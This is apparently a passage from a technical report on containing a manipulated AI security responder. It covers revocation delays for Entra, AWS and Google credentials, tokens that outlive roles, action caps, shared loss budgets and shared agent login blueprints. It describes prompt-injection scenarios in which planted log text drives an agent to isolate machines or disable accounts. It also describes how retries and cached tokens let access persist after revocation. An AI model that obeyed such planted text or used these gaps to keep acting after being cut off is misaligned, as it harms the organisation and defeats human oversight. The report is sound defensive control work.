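Revoking an agent's access can take from a few seconds to about a day, depending on the kind of credential, the product that receives it, and what the organisation withdraws. Disabling an agent's whole identity often works within minutes, but removing one of its roles can take hours to have any effect.

### Four delays

Suppose planted log entries cause the automated responder to start disabling innocent employees' accounts at 3:00 a.m. The damage stops only after four delays.

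1. Detection takes until 3:20. The responder uses its own credentials from its usual machine, so nothing looks wrong until a locked-out engineer phones the help desk.
2. The decision takes until 3:30. The analyst on duty has to work out whether the responder is mistaken or the engineer's account really is compromised, and may hesitate to switch off a security tool during an attack.
3. The revocation delay lasts until 3:35. The analyst has disabled the responder's identity, but the product still accepts its token.
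4. Requests already in progress finish later still. A product typically checks the token when a request arrives, so it may complete work that it accepted at 3:34. An order to isolate a laptop that is switched off might wait until somebody opens the laptop the next day.

These times are invented, but they illustrate that the revocation delay may be a small part of the total, here 5 minutes out of 35. In that case, faster detection would save more accounts than faster revocation. A credential broker could avoid most of the first two delays with an automatic limit, such as suspending any responder that disables three accounts in ten minutes. The revocation delay still needs attention because it lasts hours with some credentials, and an organisation may discover this only during an incident.

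### Why a token outlives the account behind it

Entra issues self-contained access tokens, which a product can check without contacting Entra. As a result, an access token that an attacker already holds keeps working until it expires, up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the user's account and revokes its sessions, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, an article by the German security company ERNW. Entra does stop accepting the user's refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that programs exchange for new access tokens.

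Microsoft tried making every token expire sooner but, according to ERNW, abandoned this as a general solution because it made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk.

Another remedy is token introspection, in which the product checks with the identity platform whether each token it receives is still active. Revocation then takes effect immediately, but every request needs an extra round trip. Entra doesn't offer introspection because, according to Microsoft, checking every call would take too many resources at its scale. That objection is fair for email and file storage but weaker for containment actions, which are rare and can easily wait a fraction of a second. A vendor could use introspection only for those actions, provided the identity platform supports it.

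A separate OAuth standard lets a program tell the identity platform that a token should no longer work. Only the platform receives this report, so it has no effect on a product that never checks tokens with the platform. Entra doesn't support this standard either.

Microsoft chose a third method, *continuous access evaluation* (CAE), in which Entra notifies products when something important happens to an account. The explanation below draws on descriptions by ERNW and Microsoft.

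1. When a program requests a token, it declares that it can handle a refusal before the token expires.
2. Entra issues a token that records this ability, if the receiving product also supports CAE.
3. An administrator disables the account, and Entra sends a notice to the product.
4. The product refuses the next request that uses the token, even though the signature and expiry time are still valid, and instructs the program to authenticate again.
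5. The program asks Entra for a new token. Entra refuses because the account is disabled.

Microsoft says the process takes effect within 15 minutes. It works only if the program makes the declaration in step 1. A thief with a stolen refresh token can leave out the declaration and request an ordinary token, which CAE doesn't protect. Ordinary tokens do sometimes stop working before they expire. ERNW cites earlier tests by Fabian Bader in which Microsoft Graph rejected some of them after an administrator deleted or disabled the user, but Bader measured each case only once.

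### What Microsoft covers for software

Continuous access evaluation covers much less for software than for people. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* sets these limits:

- The only product that supports it for software is Microsoft Graph.
- It covers service principals for line-of-business applications, which organisations build for their own use. It doesn't cover managed identities.
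- Only three events trigger revocation: an administrator disables the service principal, an administrator deletes it, or Microsoft's risk detection rates it as high risk.
- The developer has to turn the feature on.

A responder that disables accounts through Microsoft Graph can therefore qualify for CAE, if it has the right kind of identity. If the same responder isolates laptops through Defender's own interface, CAE doesn't cover those requests. After being disabled, the responder could within minutes lose its ability to disable accounts but still be able to isolate laptops up to an hour and a half later.

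Other vendors' EDR products can't join the scheme, because Microsoft offers no public interface through which they could receive the notices. ERNW describes a partial workaround using Global Secure Access, Microsoft's service for routing traffic to applications. The service supports CAE for its own token, so Entra can cut off the route to a product that doesn't support CAE itself. ERNW considers it unclear what happens if someone obtains a token through this route and then uses it outside the route.

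Microsoft extended CAE to more products in 2025 and 2026, but this did little for automated responders. *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps* (Wong, 2025) announced support in Microsoft's tools for software developers. *MC1454234* (2026) announced CAE for Dataverse, a business database, but only for users who sign in interactively.

The main change for software came on 26 August 2026, when Microsoft published guidance on revoking service principals' tokens. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* reports that an administrator can trigger revocation by marking a service principal as compromised. The administrator doesn't have to wait for Microsoft's risk detection, which might miss a manipulated agent whose requests look normal. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes*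 (2026), the guidance still covered only Microsoft Graph and applications registered for a single organisation. A responder that a vendor sells to many customers would usually not qualify.

It is less clear what happens to the newer agent identities. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to stop an agent identity from receiving tokens, but doesn't mention tokens it already has. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* states that Entra checks its login rules for agents each time an agent requests a token. It mentions that CAE can prompt a new request, but the list of workload identities that CAE supports doesn't include agent identities. An organisation should assume that a disabled agent may keep its access until its token expires, unless a test shows otherwise.

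Entra's login rules also don't apply when an agent uses an API key, a fixed secret issued by a product rather than by Entra. Disabling the agent in Entra doesn't disable its API keys, so someone has to revoke them in each product.

An agent that acts on an analyst's behalf needs a different procedure. Entra issues the agent's token to the analyst, so revocation probably depends on events on the analyst's account, such as disabling it. Disabling only the application may not be enough. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a May 2024 test in which a signed-in user's token kept working for up to 24 hours after the tester deleted the application's service principal. The application was one of Microsoft's own, and Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since.

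### How long revocation takes in practice

ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the white paper behind the article, tested CAE from the outside. ERNW first requested tokens for a long list of Microsoft's own services, declaring each time that its program supported CAE, and obtained them for 780 services. Forty of these tokens were encrypted, so ERNW couldn't inspect them. Of the other 740, 33 (about 4.5%) carried the marker that shows CAE support.

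Azure Resource Manager, the interface programs use to manage servers and other Azure resources, showed no sign of support. Neither did Intune, which manages employees' devices. Defender's interface for isolating machines isn't among the 33, but the white paper doesn't say whether ERNW tested it.

Even when a service supports CAE, its tokens may not be protected. ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs often requested ordinary tokens from services that support CAE. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) found CAE tokens in only three applications over 30 days of logins in one small organisation.

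ERNW then measured how quickly four services cut off access: Microsoft Graph, Exchange (email), SharePoint (files) and Teams (chat and meetings). It triggered each event three times per service, and a script sent a request every 10 seconds until the service refused one. The table gives the shortest and longest times, in minutes and seconds, for the events most relevant to stopping a responder.

| Event | Microsoft Graph | Exchange | SharePoint | Teams |
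|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator deletes the account | 0:10–0:20 | 0:40–1:30 | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20–1:30 |
| Administrator disables the account | 0:20–2:00 | 1:50–5:10 | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20 |
| Administrator revokes the account's refresh tokens | 0:50–5:00 | 2:50–5:00 | 0:20–0:30 | 0:10–0:20 |
| Entra rates the account as high risk | 2:40–5:00 | 2:50–5:20 | 2:20–3:30 | 2:10–2:40 |

SharePoint and Teams usually refused requests within 10 to 40 seconds, except after a high-risk rating. Exchange often took about five minutes. Microsoft Graph, which matters most for a responder, was the least predictable.

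The results suggest that disabling an identity is better than only revoking its sessions. On Microsoft Graph, disabling the test account took at most two minutes, whereas revoking its refresh tokens took five minutes in two of the three tests. However, all the tests used an ordinary user account, not a service principal or an agent identity, and three measurements per case are too few to establish a typical time.

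The real delays may also be somewhat longer, because the script stopped at the first refusal. ERNW noticed that a service sometimes accepted further requests after refusing one, presumably because some of its servers receive the notice later than others. An agent that keeps retrying might therefore get a few more requests through.

When the test account was already rated high-risk, a second high-risk event did not revoke its token within 20 minutes. If service principals behave the same way, marking a responder that Entra has already flagged as compromised might do nothing, so disabling the responder would be safer.

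One control, a rule that allowed access only from the company network, worked immediately in every test. After setting the rule, ERNW obtained a token on that network and used it from a home connection. All four services refused the first request. The rule protects well against a thief on another network, but the token continued to work from the company network, where a manipulated agent normally runs.

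### Tokens that last a day

Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for ordinary ones. It reasons that short lifetimes are unnecessary if Entra can revoke a token at any time. ERNW found token lifetimes of 20.7 to 26.9 hours in 7 of the 33 services that support CAE. The token for Microsoft Graph lasted 24.1 hours. Microsoft also gives a token lifetime of 24 hours for workload identities that use CAE.

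The owner of a responder therefore has to choose between fast revocation and a short token lifetime. With CAE, the organisation can cut off the responder within minutes of learning about a problem. But if somebody copies the token and nobody notices, the thief can use it for about 12 hours on average, compared with 30 to 45 minutes for an ordinary token. CAE is better for dealing with a manipulated agent, because a short lifetime does little against one, while an ordinary token is better if a theft goes unnoticed.

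For users, an organisation can combine short-lived tokens with continuous access evaluation (CAE). ERNW recommends a login rule that sets how often users must sign in again, because any value reduces the token's lifetime to the usual 60 to 90 minutes without disabling CAE. However, Microsoft lists this setting among the controls that don't apply to agent identities. An agent's owner can still leave CAE off and accept ordinary tokens.

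### A token that outlives its role

Just-in-time elevation depends on access ending when the role ends. This may not happen if the token lists the agent's roles and the product relies on that list.

Suppose a responder receives a role for 60 minutes, and its tokens also last 60 minutes. It requests a new token in minute 59. PIM removes the role in minute 60, but the token still lists the role and remains valid until minute 119. A product that checks only the token would accept the responder's containment requests for almost an hour after the role expired.

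Routine token renewal can cause this, even without a well-timed attack. If the responder gets its first token in minute 0 and its software renews tokens five minutes before they expire, it will get the second in minute 55. That token lasts until minute 115.

In the worst case, access lasts almost as long as the elevation window plus the token lifetime. The extra time matters most when the window is short.

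| Elevation window | Longest possible access with a one-hour token | Longest possible access with a 24-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes | About 24 hours 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | About 2 hours | About 25 hours |
| 8 hours | About 9 hours | About 32 hours |

With one-hour tokens, shortening the window from an hour to ten minutes therefore reduces the worst case only from about 120 minutes to 70, even though the window itself is six times shorter.

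CAE may not close this gap, because Microsoft's lists of CAE events for users and for software do not include role removal. ERNW did not test whether a product detects such a change before the token expires, and calls this an open question. The last column of the table therefore shows a possibility, not a measured result. Microsoft Graph might look up some roles separately for each request.

An organisation can measure this delay with a harmless role. It gives a test agent the role for a few minutes, then has the agent request a token just before the role expires and repeat a permitted request until the product refuses it. If the delay is too long, a tool server that holds the token can enforce the end time by refusing to forward containment requests after minute 60.

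### The managed-identity cache

The overrun can last several hours for a managed identity, even if its token doesn't use CAE. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* explains that Azure caches a managed identity's tokens for around 24 hours per product, for speed and reliability. The responder can therefore receive a token that Azure obtained earlier, and the organisation can't force a refresh.

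The token lists a responder's groups and certain roles. If an administrator removes the responder from a group, the cached token may still list that group, and Microsoft warns that the change may not take effect for several hours. The cache also delays new permissions.

Suppose members of an organisation's "emergency containment" group may shut down cloud servers. A workflow adds the responder to the group during an incident and removes it an hour later. The membership list is correct throughout, but the responder's actual access depends on its cached token. The responder might therefore be unable to act during that hour and then able to act for much of the following day.

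Microsoft suggests giving the permissions directly to a *user-assigned* managed identity instead of to a group, so that Azure doesn't depend on a group entry in an old token. An administrator creates this kind of identity separately and can attach it to several machines, so it can serve the purpose of a group. According to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC*, the removal of an Azure role can take up to 10 minutes to take effect. For some built-in roles that give access to stored data, removal can take several hours if the role was assigned across a management group, which is a collection of Azure subscriptions.

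The suggestion helps with Azure resources such as servers, but not with permissions that always appear in the token, including the app roles that control what a program may do through many interfaces. For these, a service principal with its own certificate is easier to cut off than a managed identity, although the organisation then has to protect the certificate.

### Revocation on AWS and Google Cloud

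On AWS, an administrator can remove permissions from temporary credentials before they expire. The credentials remain valid until expiry, but *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS evaluates their permissions at each request. If an administrator removes a role's right to shut down servers, programs that already hold credentials for the role lose that right too, once the change has spread through AWS's systems.

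An administrator can also cut off existing sessions by their start time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that adds a rule to the role. The rule denies every action to sessions that began before a cut-off time. AWS sets this time about 30 seconds in the future because the rule takes time to reach all its systems.

Revoking a role's active sessions works well against a thief who has copied one set of credentials, but not against a manipulated agent. If the analyst revokes sessions at 3:30:00, the rule blocks those that began before about 3:30:30. The role's trust policy still allows the responder to assume the role, so it can start a new session at 3:31. Its software may do this automatically after the first refusal. The analyst also has to remove the responder from the trust policy or add a rule that denies its requests regardless of when the session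 began.

The "Revoke active sessions" button in AWS affects every session of the role, so healthy responders that share the role also lose access until they start new sessions. AWS policy conditions can block a single session instead, but a night analyst may not have time to write such a rule carefully. Giving each responder its own role is simpler.

The 30 seconds is an allowance by AWS, not a measurement. The closest measurement is for a different credential, the long-lived access key. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* mentions research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that a deleted AWS key could still create new credentials for about 4 seconds.

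Leon, who writes for the security company Aikido, ran similar tests on Google Cloud in 2026. He deleted an API key, sent three to five requests a second, and recorded the last one Google accepted. This method captures the whole delay, whereas ERNW's script stopped at the first refusal.

| Google credential that Leon deleted | Time until it stopped working |
|---|---|
| Service account key | About 5 seconds |
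| Newer type of key for Gemini | About 1 minute |
| Ordinary API key | About 8 to 23 minutes (median about 16, ten trials) |

The service account key is the most relevant to a responder because service accounts are Google's workload identities. Leon doesn't report whether access tokens already obtained with such a key also stopped working.

Retrying can help an agent get through with an ordinary API key that has been deleted. Google's servers received the deletion at different times, so some requests succeeded while others failed. From a machine in one Asian region, a median of 22% of requests succeeded over the whole period. At that rate, an agent that tried ten times would have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.78¹⁰), if the attempts were independent. A responder's software can sensibly retry after a lost connection, but after a refusal for lack of authorisation it should authenticate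 again once and stop if that fails.

Leon points out that such delays defeat just-in-time credentials. A broker that issued an API key for a five-minute task would have to assume the key still worked 23 minutes after deletion. Google declined to fix the delay and described it as a known property of the system.

Organisations that use Okta, another identity platform or another vendor's EDR product can measure their own delay in the same way. The test should use the same type of credential as the responder, attempt a containment action on a spare machine or account, and continue for several minutes after the first refusal.

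### Stopping the agent directly

A manipulated agent usually runs on machines that the organisation controls, so the organisation can shut down the agent's process or block its network connection without waiting for its token to expire. This prevents new requests from the agent, but not from a thief who has a copy of the token.

Analysts can withdraw access more precisely when a tool server or credential broker keeps the token away from the model. As soon as an analyst suspends the agent's containment actions, the server or broker can refuse the next containment request. The agent can still read logs and help with the investigation, but analysts should no longer rely on its conclusions.

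After stopping the program, the analyst should also disable the agent's identity and treat any existing token as usable until it expires, because the attacker may have stolen a credential. Somebody also has to cancel containment requests still waiting in other products and restore the accounts the agent disabled. Before restarting the agent, somebody should clear its old files and conversation history, which may still contain the planted text.

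The organisation needs to prepare this switch before an incident. Microsoft provides a login rule that blocks all agent identities at once, but recommends running it first in a mode that only reports what it would block. The rule would also stop any other agents helping with the response. Disabling only the responder avoids this, but the analyst on duty needs to know which identity it uses and have the role required to disable it. If a vendor runs the responder on its own servers, the analyst also needs a way to have the vendor stop it at any hour.

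## How much harm fits inside an elevation window?

Microsoft Defender's rate limit allows a manipulated agent to isolate 1,500 machines in 15 minutes. The agent could order 2,000 machines isolated in a handful of requests through some other vendors' products. A shorter window reduces the damage only if it closes before somebody stops the agent, but a cap on the number of machines limits the damage however long the window lasts.

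### A bound on harmful actions

A simple formula gives the largest number of harmful actions, N, that an agent can complete in one elevation window:

N = min(A, C, r × min(W, d + e))

- A is the number of assets, such as laptops or accounts, that the agent's permissions reach.
- C is a cap on actions, enforced by something outside the agent.
- r is the rate at which the agent can act.
- W is the usable window. This can be longer than the official one, because a token may outlive the role behind it.
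- d is the time people need to detect the problem and decide to stop the agent.
- e is the revocation delay, which ranges from seconds to about a day.

The agent's time runs out when the window closes or when products start rejecting its requests, whichever comes first. The formula gives a worst case, in which the agent starts immediately, never pauses and succeeds every time.

If nobody notices, a responder that can isolate any of 2,000 machines and has no cap could isolate 900 of them in a 15-minute window and all 2,000 in a one-hour window. This assumes it isolates one machine per second.

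Now suppose that detection and decision take five minutes, and revocation takes another five. The agent has 600 seconds, so the 15-minute and one-hour windows both allow 600 isolations. Shortening the window from an hour to 15 minutes would gain an organisation nothing in this case.

With a cap of five, the agent can isolate at most five machines in any of these cases, even if nobody is watching. The credential broker, the tool server or the product has to enforce the cap, because an attacker's text in the model's context may override an instruction placed there.

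An organisation can also reduce A. Microsoft requires a user who isolates a machine through Defender to have access to that machine's device group, so a responder acting on an analyst's behalf might reach only the laptops in one office. Microsoft's instructions list no such condition for a responder that uses its own application permission, so the broker or tool server would have to check the target.

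### What real products allow

Defender's documented limit can replace the assumed rate. Its interface accepts up to 100 isolation calls a minute and 1,500 an hour, with one machine per call. At the maximum rate, a responder can send more than one call per second for 15 minutes before it reaches the hourly limit.

| Situation, with 2,000 reachable machines | At one per second | At Defender's limit |
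|---|---|---|
| 15-minute window, nobody notices | 900 | 1,500 |
| One-hour window, nobody notices | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Either window, agent stopped after 10 minutes | 600 | 1,000 |
| Any of these with a cap of five | 5 | 5 |

If Microsoft counts by the clock hour, an agent whose one-hour window spans two clock hours could reach all 2,000 machines. Either way, the limit only slows the agent down. According to Microsoft's *Handling REST API errors*, a program that exceeds a limit gets a refusal that can include the number of seconds to wait before retrying.

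Limiting the number of calls may not limit how many machines an agent can isolate, because one call can cover many machines. Palo Alto Networks' *Response Action* allows up to 1,000 machines in a single isolation request, so two requests would cover every machine in the example. Elastic's *Isolate an endpoint* allows 250, so it would take eight. With products like these, the window's length hardly matters, because an agent can send eight requests in less time than an analyst needs to read the first alert.

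Some connecting software allows tighter limits. A connector from TheHive Project, which links an incident-response tool to the Palo Alto product, accepts one isolation target at a time unless an administrator changes the setting. Its documentation calls this default "a safety mechanism". ServiceNow's *Rate limit configuration in Microsoft Defender for Endpoint integration* describes settings for calls per minute and per hour. The hourly default is 1,500, the same as Microsoft's own limit, but an organisation could set it to 20. Requests over the limit wait in a queue, with a default timeout of 75 minutes. A queued request might still run after a manipulated agent has lost its role, so whoever stops the agent should also check the queue.

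The model's speed can also limit r, but only if the agent considers each machine separately. Gemini 4 took 6.1 seconds per alert in Canale's tests, and an agent that spent that long on each machine would isolate about 147 in 15 minutes. If the agent can run commands, it can instead write a short script that isolates every machine on a list. If the isolation tool accepts a list, the agent can isolate them all with one decision.

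In March 2026, attackers took over an administrator's account at the medical technology company Stryker in Intune, Microsoft's device management service. They wiped almost 80,000 devices "in a matter of hours", according to an unnamed source cited in TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*. Even if the attack took eight hours, it averaged nearly three devices a second. No AI agent was involved, but a manipulated agent with the same permission could send the same commands.

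Undoing a mass isolation also takes time. Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API* gives the same limits for releasing machines, so releasing 1,500 would take at least 15 minutes, and any others might have to wait for the next hour. Microsoft warns that an isolated machine can't reach Defender's cloud service if all its traffic goes through a company VPN (an encrypted connection to the office network). The release order presumably wouldn't reach it either, so somebody would have to repair the machine by hand.

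### The attacker opens the window

An elevation window protects an administrator's role partly because a thief is unlikely to find the role active. A responder largely loses that protection.

If the administrator activates the role once a week for two hours, a thief who arrives at a random moment and can't wait has a 1.2% chance of finding it active. A thief who does find it active has an hour left on average, so the average across all such thefts is about 43 seconds of use. If the organisation halves the window to one hour, both the chance and the remaining time halve, and the average falls to about 11 seconds.

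When an attacker manipulates a responder, his own activity sets off the alert that opens the window, just as the responder starts to read his text, so he doesn't depend on luck. If the manipulation works, he gets the whole window, which is two hours, or one hour if the window is halved. Halving the window cuts the thief's average time by three-quarters but the manipulator's by only half. If people stop the responder before the shorter window closes, halving doesn't cut the manipulator's time at all.

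The attacker doesn't need to coordinate these events, because the intrusion attempt and the planted text can arrive in the same network request, as Pandey and Bhujang point out. Delaying the elevation wouldn't help much, since the text would still be in the log when the window opened.

The attacker may also be able to lengthen d by setting off the alert at 3 a.m., when one tired analyst is on duty, or during a real malware outbreak, when an agent that isolates dozens of machines seems to be doing its job. The five minutes in the example might be realistic on a quiet weekday morning but far too short in either of these situations.

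### Repeated requests and several agents

The formula covers one window, but an attacker can set off another alert when the window closes. If he does so every half hour from midnight to 6 a.m., he opens 12 windows. With a cap of five isolations per window, the agent can still isolate 60 machines by morning. Small batches also attract less attention than a large one, so the isolations may go unnoticed all night.

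To handle bursts of alerts, the remediation system by Koutidis and colleagues limits the number of actions in each processing cycle and imposes a waiting period before the same detection rule can trigger another action against the same target. The waiting period prevents an attacker from repeatedly triggering one rule to make the system act against one server. The attacker could still trigger a different rule or steer the agent to a different machine, so an organisation also needs a daily limit on total actions.

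The limit on total harm has to cover all the organisation's agents together. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with limits of $50,000 per order and on how often it could order. The company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. When a price alert led the agents to buy at the same time, every order passed its own checks, yet the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times what it could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, the exposure was 48 times what the company could tolerate.

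Mohammadi's remedy is one shared account for the whole group. Before an agent acts, trusted software estimates the loss that would remain after any recovery and reserves that amount from the account. If the balance is too low, the software refuses the action or refers it to somebody with separate authority. This kept exposure within the limit in all 300 runs of the main simulation. An attacker who split a large transfer into many small ones got $1.5 million past the individual checks but only $459,000 past the shared account.

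These purchases were simulated, with prices that Mohammadi constructed, so the figures don't apply to security teams, but the basic problem does because several copies of a responder may read the same poisoned log. Mohammadi also analysed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test of planted instructions from 2024. On average, agents with different tasks that met the same planted instruction took the same outside action in 84% of runs, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. Newer models may well resist more of these instructions, but ten copies of one responder, all running the same model, are likely to make the same mistake. A cap of five isolations per copy would then allow 50 in total.

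The harm also depends on whether a limit is checked before or after each action. Mohammadi simulated a circuit breaker that stops all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were observed instantly, but reached 2.2 times the limit when each loss took 50 of the simulation's 1,000 time steps to become visible. A rule that suspends a responder after its third isolation could fail in the same way if it counts isolations in a log that arrives five minutes late. At Defender's maximum rate, the responder could isolate another 500 machines during that delay. A broker that counts each request before forwarding it doesn't have this delay.

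Even a shared account can let harm through if it resets fully at the start of each period. In a test with three such periods, an attacker who spread his actions across them got 72% of his campaign through. Mohammadi suggests short accounting periods to limit bursts and longer ones to limit campaigns. For a responder, that could mean at most five isolations in 15 minutes and 20 in a day.

### When one action is enough

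N is a count of actions, and one action can do more harm than a hundred others. Isolating 20 employee laptops for an hour is a nuisance, but isolating the mail server affects everyone, and wiping a server with no backup may cause permanent data loss.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to reverse them. Some change nothing, so there is nothing to reverse. Some can be reversed exactly, usually with little effort. Others can't be reversed, but the agent can compensate for them, and the rest can't be reversed or compensated for. Once the agent has acted, better planning or a better model can't remove the effort of reversal or the effects that can't be reversed.

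An analyst can reverse most containment actions, for example by releasing an isolated laptop or re-enabling a disabled account, although the employee doesn't get the lost working hours back. A forced password reset is harder to reverse exactly, because the employee has to choose a new password. Wiping a device or deleting the only copy of a file may leave nothing to restore.

For an action that cannot be compensated for, W, d and e hardly matter. The agent needs only one successful request, so any window long enough for legitimate use is also long enough for the harm. Faster detection can only help prevent the next such action. The organisation therefore has to withhold the permission or require approval for each use.

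In response to the Stryker attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. Human approval isn't reliable by itself, but it is most useful for rare requests like these.

Sometimes a responder can do without the dangerous action. The system by Koutidis and colleagues has a fixed list of actions that includes both quarantining and deleting a file. Quarantine usually keeps a malicious file from running and lets an analyst restore the file if the agent was wrong. An organisation could therefore leave deletion to people and lose little.

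A cap can also reflect severity if each action has its own point value. Isolating a laptop might use 1 point and isolating a server 20, with a daily limit of 25. Mohammadi found that such values need a margin for error. When the software used half the correct value, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, and the recorded total didn't show the overrun. When it used four times the correct value, the agents could carry out only 5% of the proposed business, but somebody would notice and fix that. The values also have to allow for actions that do more harm in combination, since isolating one of two backup servers is a small problem but isolating both at once could be a disaster.

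### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed *elastic least privilege*, which limits how much extra authority an agent can hold and for how long. It combines several of the ideas above in one credential broker and builds on older schemes that gave employees a budget for risky access. The numbers below come from the proposal's worked example.

1. The agent starts with a small set of permissions that cost nothing to hold. Its owner also sets an outer limit on what it can request.
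2. The broker grants each extra permission as a lease, which ends automatically. More powerful permissions have shorter leases. The agent can hold permission to read something for at most 60 minutes, and permission to change it for at most 20.
3. Each lease draws on a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The basic price per minute is 1 unit for reading, 3 for changing and 9 for administering. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.
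4. Repeated requests raise the price. Every earlier request counts, including those the broker refused, but the effect of each one halves every 30 minutes.
5. The price also rises as the agent approaches the forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or communicate externally. A session with one of these three properties pays 1.5 times the basic price, and a session with two pays 3 times. The broker refuses any request that would add the third, even if the budget is full.
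6. If the budget reaches zero, the broker withdraws all the extra permissions at once.

Active leases therefore use up the budget at a rate of s × Σ(h × w) per minute. For each lease, w is the base rate and h is the increase for repeated requests. The multiplier s accounts for approaching a forbidden combination. The broker also grants a lease automatically only if the remaining budget would last at least ten minutes at the new total rate.

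These rules limit how much authority the agent can hold over time. In any period, the basic rate for the agent's extra permissions, multiplied by the minutes it holds them, can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any additions the owner approves. Starting from a full budget, with no additions, the limit for one hour is 600 + (5 × 60) = 900 units. That covers 300 minutes of permission to change one thing, or less once the multipliers apply. The limit holds whatever the model does, provided that all the agent's access goes through the broker and that credentials expire with their leases. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a revocation delay can push exposure above the limit.

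In their simulated attack on the coding agent that summarises public bug reports, the planted instruction is to collect the user's private code and publish it. Each minute, the agent requests read access to another private repository. The first permission uses 3.5 units of the budget a minute. Eight permissions together use 49.3 units a minute, and the budget can't support a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the broker withdraws all eight permissions, more than 40 minutes before their leases would have ended.

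The budget limited the agent to eight private repositories, each for between 11 and 18 minutes, but it would not have stopped the agent from publishing private code. Four minutes after first requesting private code, with plenty of budget left, the agent asked for permission to propose a change to a public repository, which would have let it publish the code. The broker refused because the session already combined untrusted text with private data. It refused a second attempt for the same reason, even though the agent had by then lost access to the private repositories.

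Parkinson and colleagues describe their simulation as an illustrative example, with settings chosen to make the mechanism visible, and say it should not be read as an empirical result. They also say their bound "limits exposure rather than harm", since an agent can disclose data within seconds. They recommend either banning authority whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for every use.

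For a responder, the bound depends heavily on how finely the broker divides permissions. Suppose isolation counts as changing something, and the session has read untrusted logs but no sensitive data. Permission to isolate any machine in the company would use 9 units a minute (3 × 3). A full 20-minute lease would use 180 units, well within the budget, and in that time Defender would let the agent isolate 1,500 machines, which would shut down most of the company.

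If the broker required a separate permission for each machine, an agent that requested one machine after another and held each permission for six seconds would isolate about 20 machines before the broker referred a request to the owner. By then, repetition would have raised the charge for a new permission to about 55 units a minute. This calculation is rough and uses the example's settings, but it shows why the scheme works much better with credentials for single actions. Isolating a machine takes a moment and the agent has no reason to hold the permission for longer, so an organisation could also charge for each isolation, as Mohammadi's account does.

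The proposal also shows prices to the agent's planner, the component that chooses its actions, to encourage it to pick cheaper options and return permissions early. In the worked example, an agent fixing a faulty program first requests permission to read the code, requests permission to change it only when it has a repair, and then gives up both permissions. This costs 93 units, against 240 for requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start. It is not known whether real models would respond to prices this way. A manipulated agent might ignore them, or use the higher prices to find out which resources are sensitive.

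An attacker could also exploit the budget by setting off minor alerts until the responder has used it up, then beginning the real intrusion when the responder can no longer act. Parkinson and colleagues classify this as an attack on availability and not a safety failure. That is fair for most agents, but a responder that can't isolate an infected laptop has failed at its main job. Keeping a separate reserve for the most serious alerts would help, as long as the attacker can't set those off as easily.

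## What still holds standing power once the agent has none?

Removing an agent's standing privilege moves that power to whatever grants the agent temporary access. This includes the credential broker and its policies, the people who approve requests, the tool servers that keep tokens, and the credential the agent logs in with. When Compass Security tested Microsoft Entra in mid-2026, a ten-minute token was enough to create a permanent administrator.

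### Logging in before having a credential

A broker shouldn't issue credentials to unidentified software, so an agent has to prove its identity before it can request any. Software normally does that with a credential, which the agent doesn't have yet. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox.

Their solution is to separate the login identity from the authority to act. The login identity proves only which program is asking. The system grants authority later, after checking the user behind the task, the policy and the requested call. A responder's login might then let it submit a request to isolate laptop 4471, but wouldn't let it isolate anything directly. Someone who stole the login would still have to get each request past the broker, much as an attacker who manipulates the agent would.

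Just-in-time elevation works only if the broker examines each request. If the broker grants whatever a logged-in agent requests, anyone who holds the agent's login credential can get all the access the broker can grant.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used a tool called ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. The attackers' AI agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organisations.

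SPIRE avoids a stored secret by checking which program is requesting an identity and which machine it runs on. The standing power belongs to SPIRE's central server, which signs every program's identity. An attacker who controls that server can impersonate the responder without stealing anything from it. This is still an improvement, because one server is easier to guard than a secret on every machine.

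### One login for many agents

Entra also separates logging in from permissions, but many agents can share one login. Each agent identity comes from a *blueprint*, a template that can serve any number of agents. Compass Security found that only the blueprint can hold login credentials. When an agent works without a signed-in user, it gets access in three steps, according to Microsoft:

1. The service that runs the agent logs in to Entra with the blueprint's credential.
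2. The service obtains a token for one agent identity made from that blueprint.
3. The service uses this token to request an access token for a product, with that agent's permissions.

None of these steps depends on the task, so anyone who has the blueprint's credential can get tokens for all of its agents. If an organisation creates its responder and an email summariser from the same blueprint, a secret leaked from the summariser's server would let a thief act as the responder.

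The blueprint can also create new agents. Compass Security found this permission in every token it obtained for a blueprint, even when Entra's settings didn't show it. New agents can inherit permissions that an administrator approved once for the blueprint, and an auditor who looks only at the agent's own record won't see them. Microsoft explains that with one setting, agents also receive permissions added to the blueprint later. If an analyst disables a misused responder but leaves its blueprint active, someone who has stolen the blueprint's credential can create a replacement.

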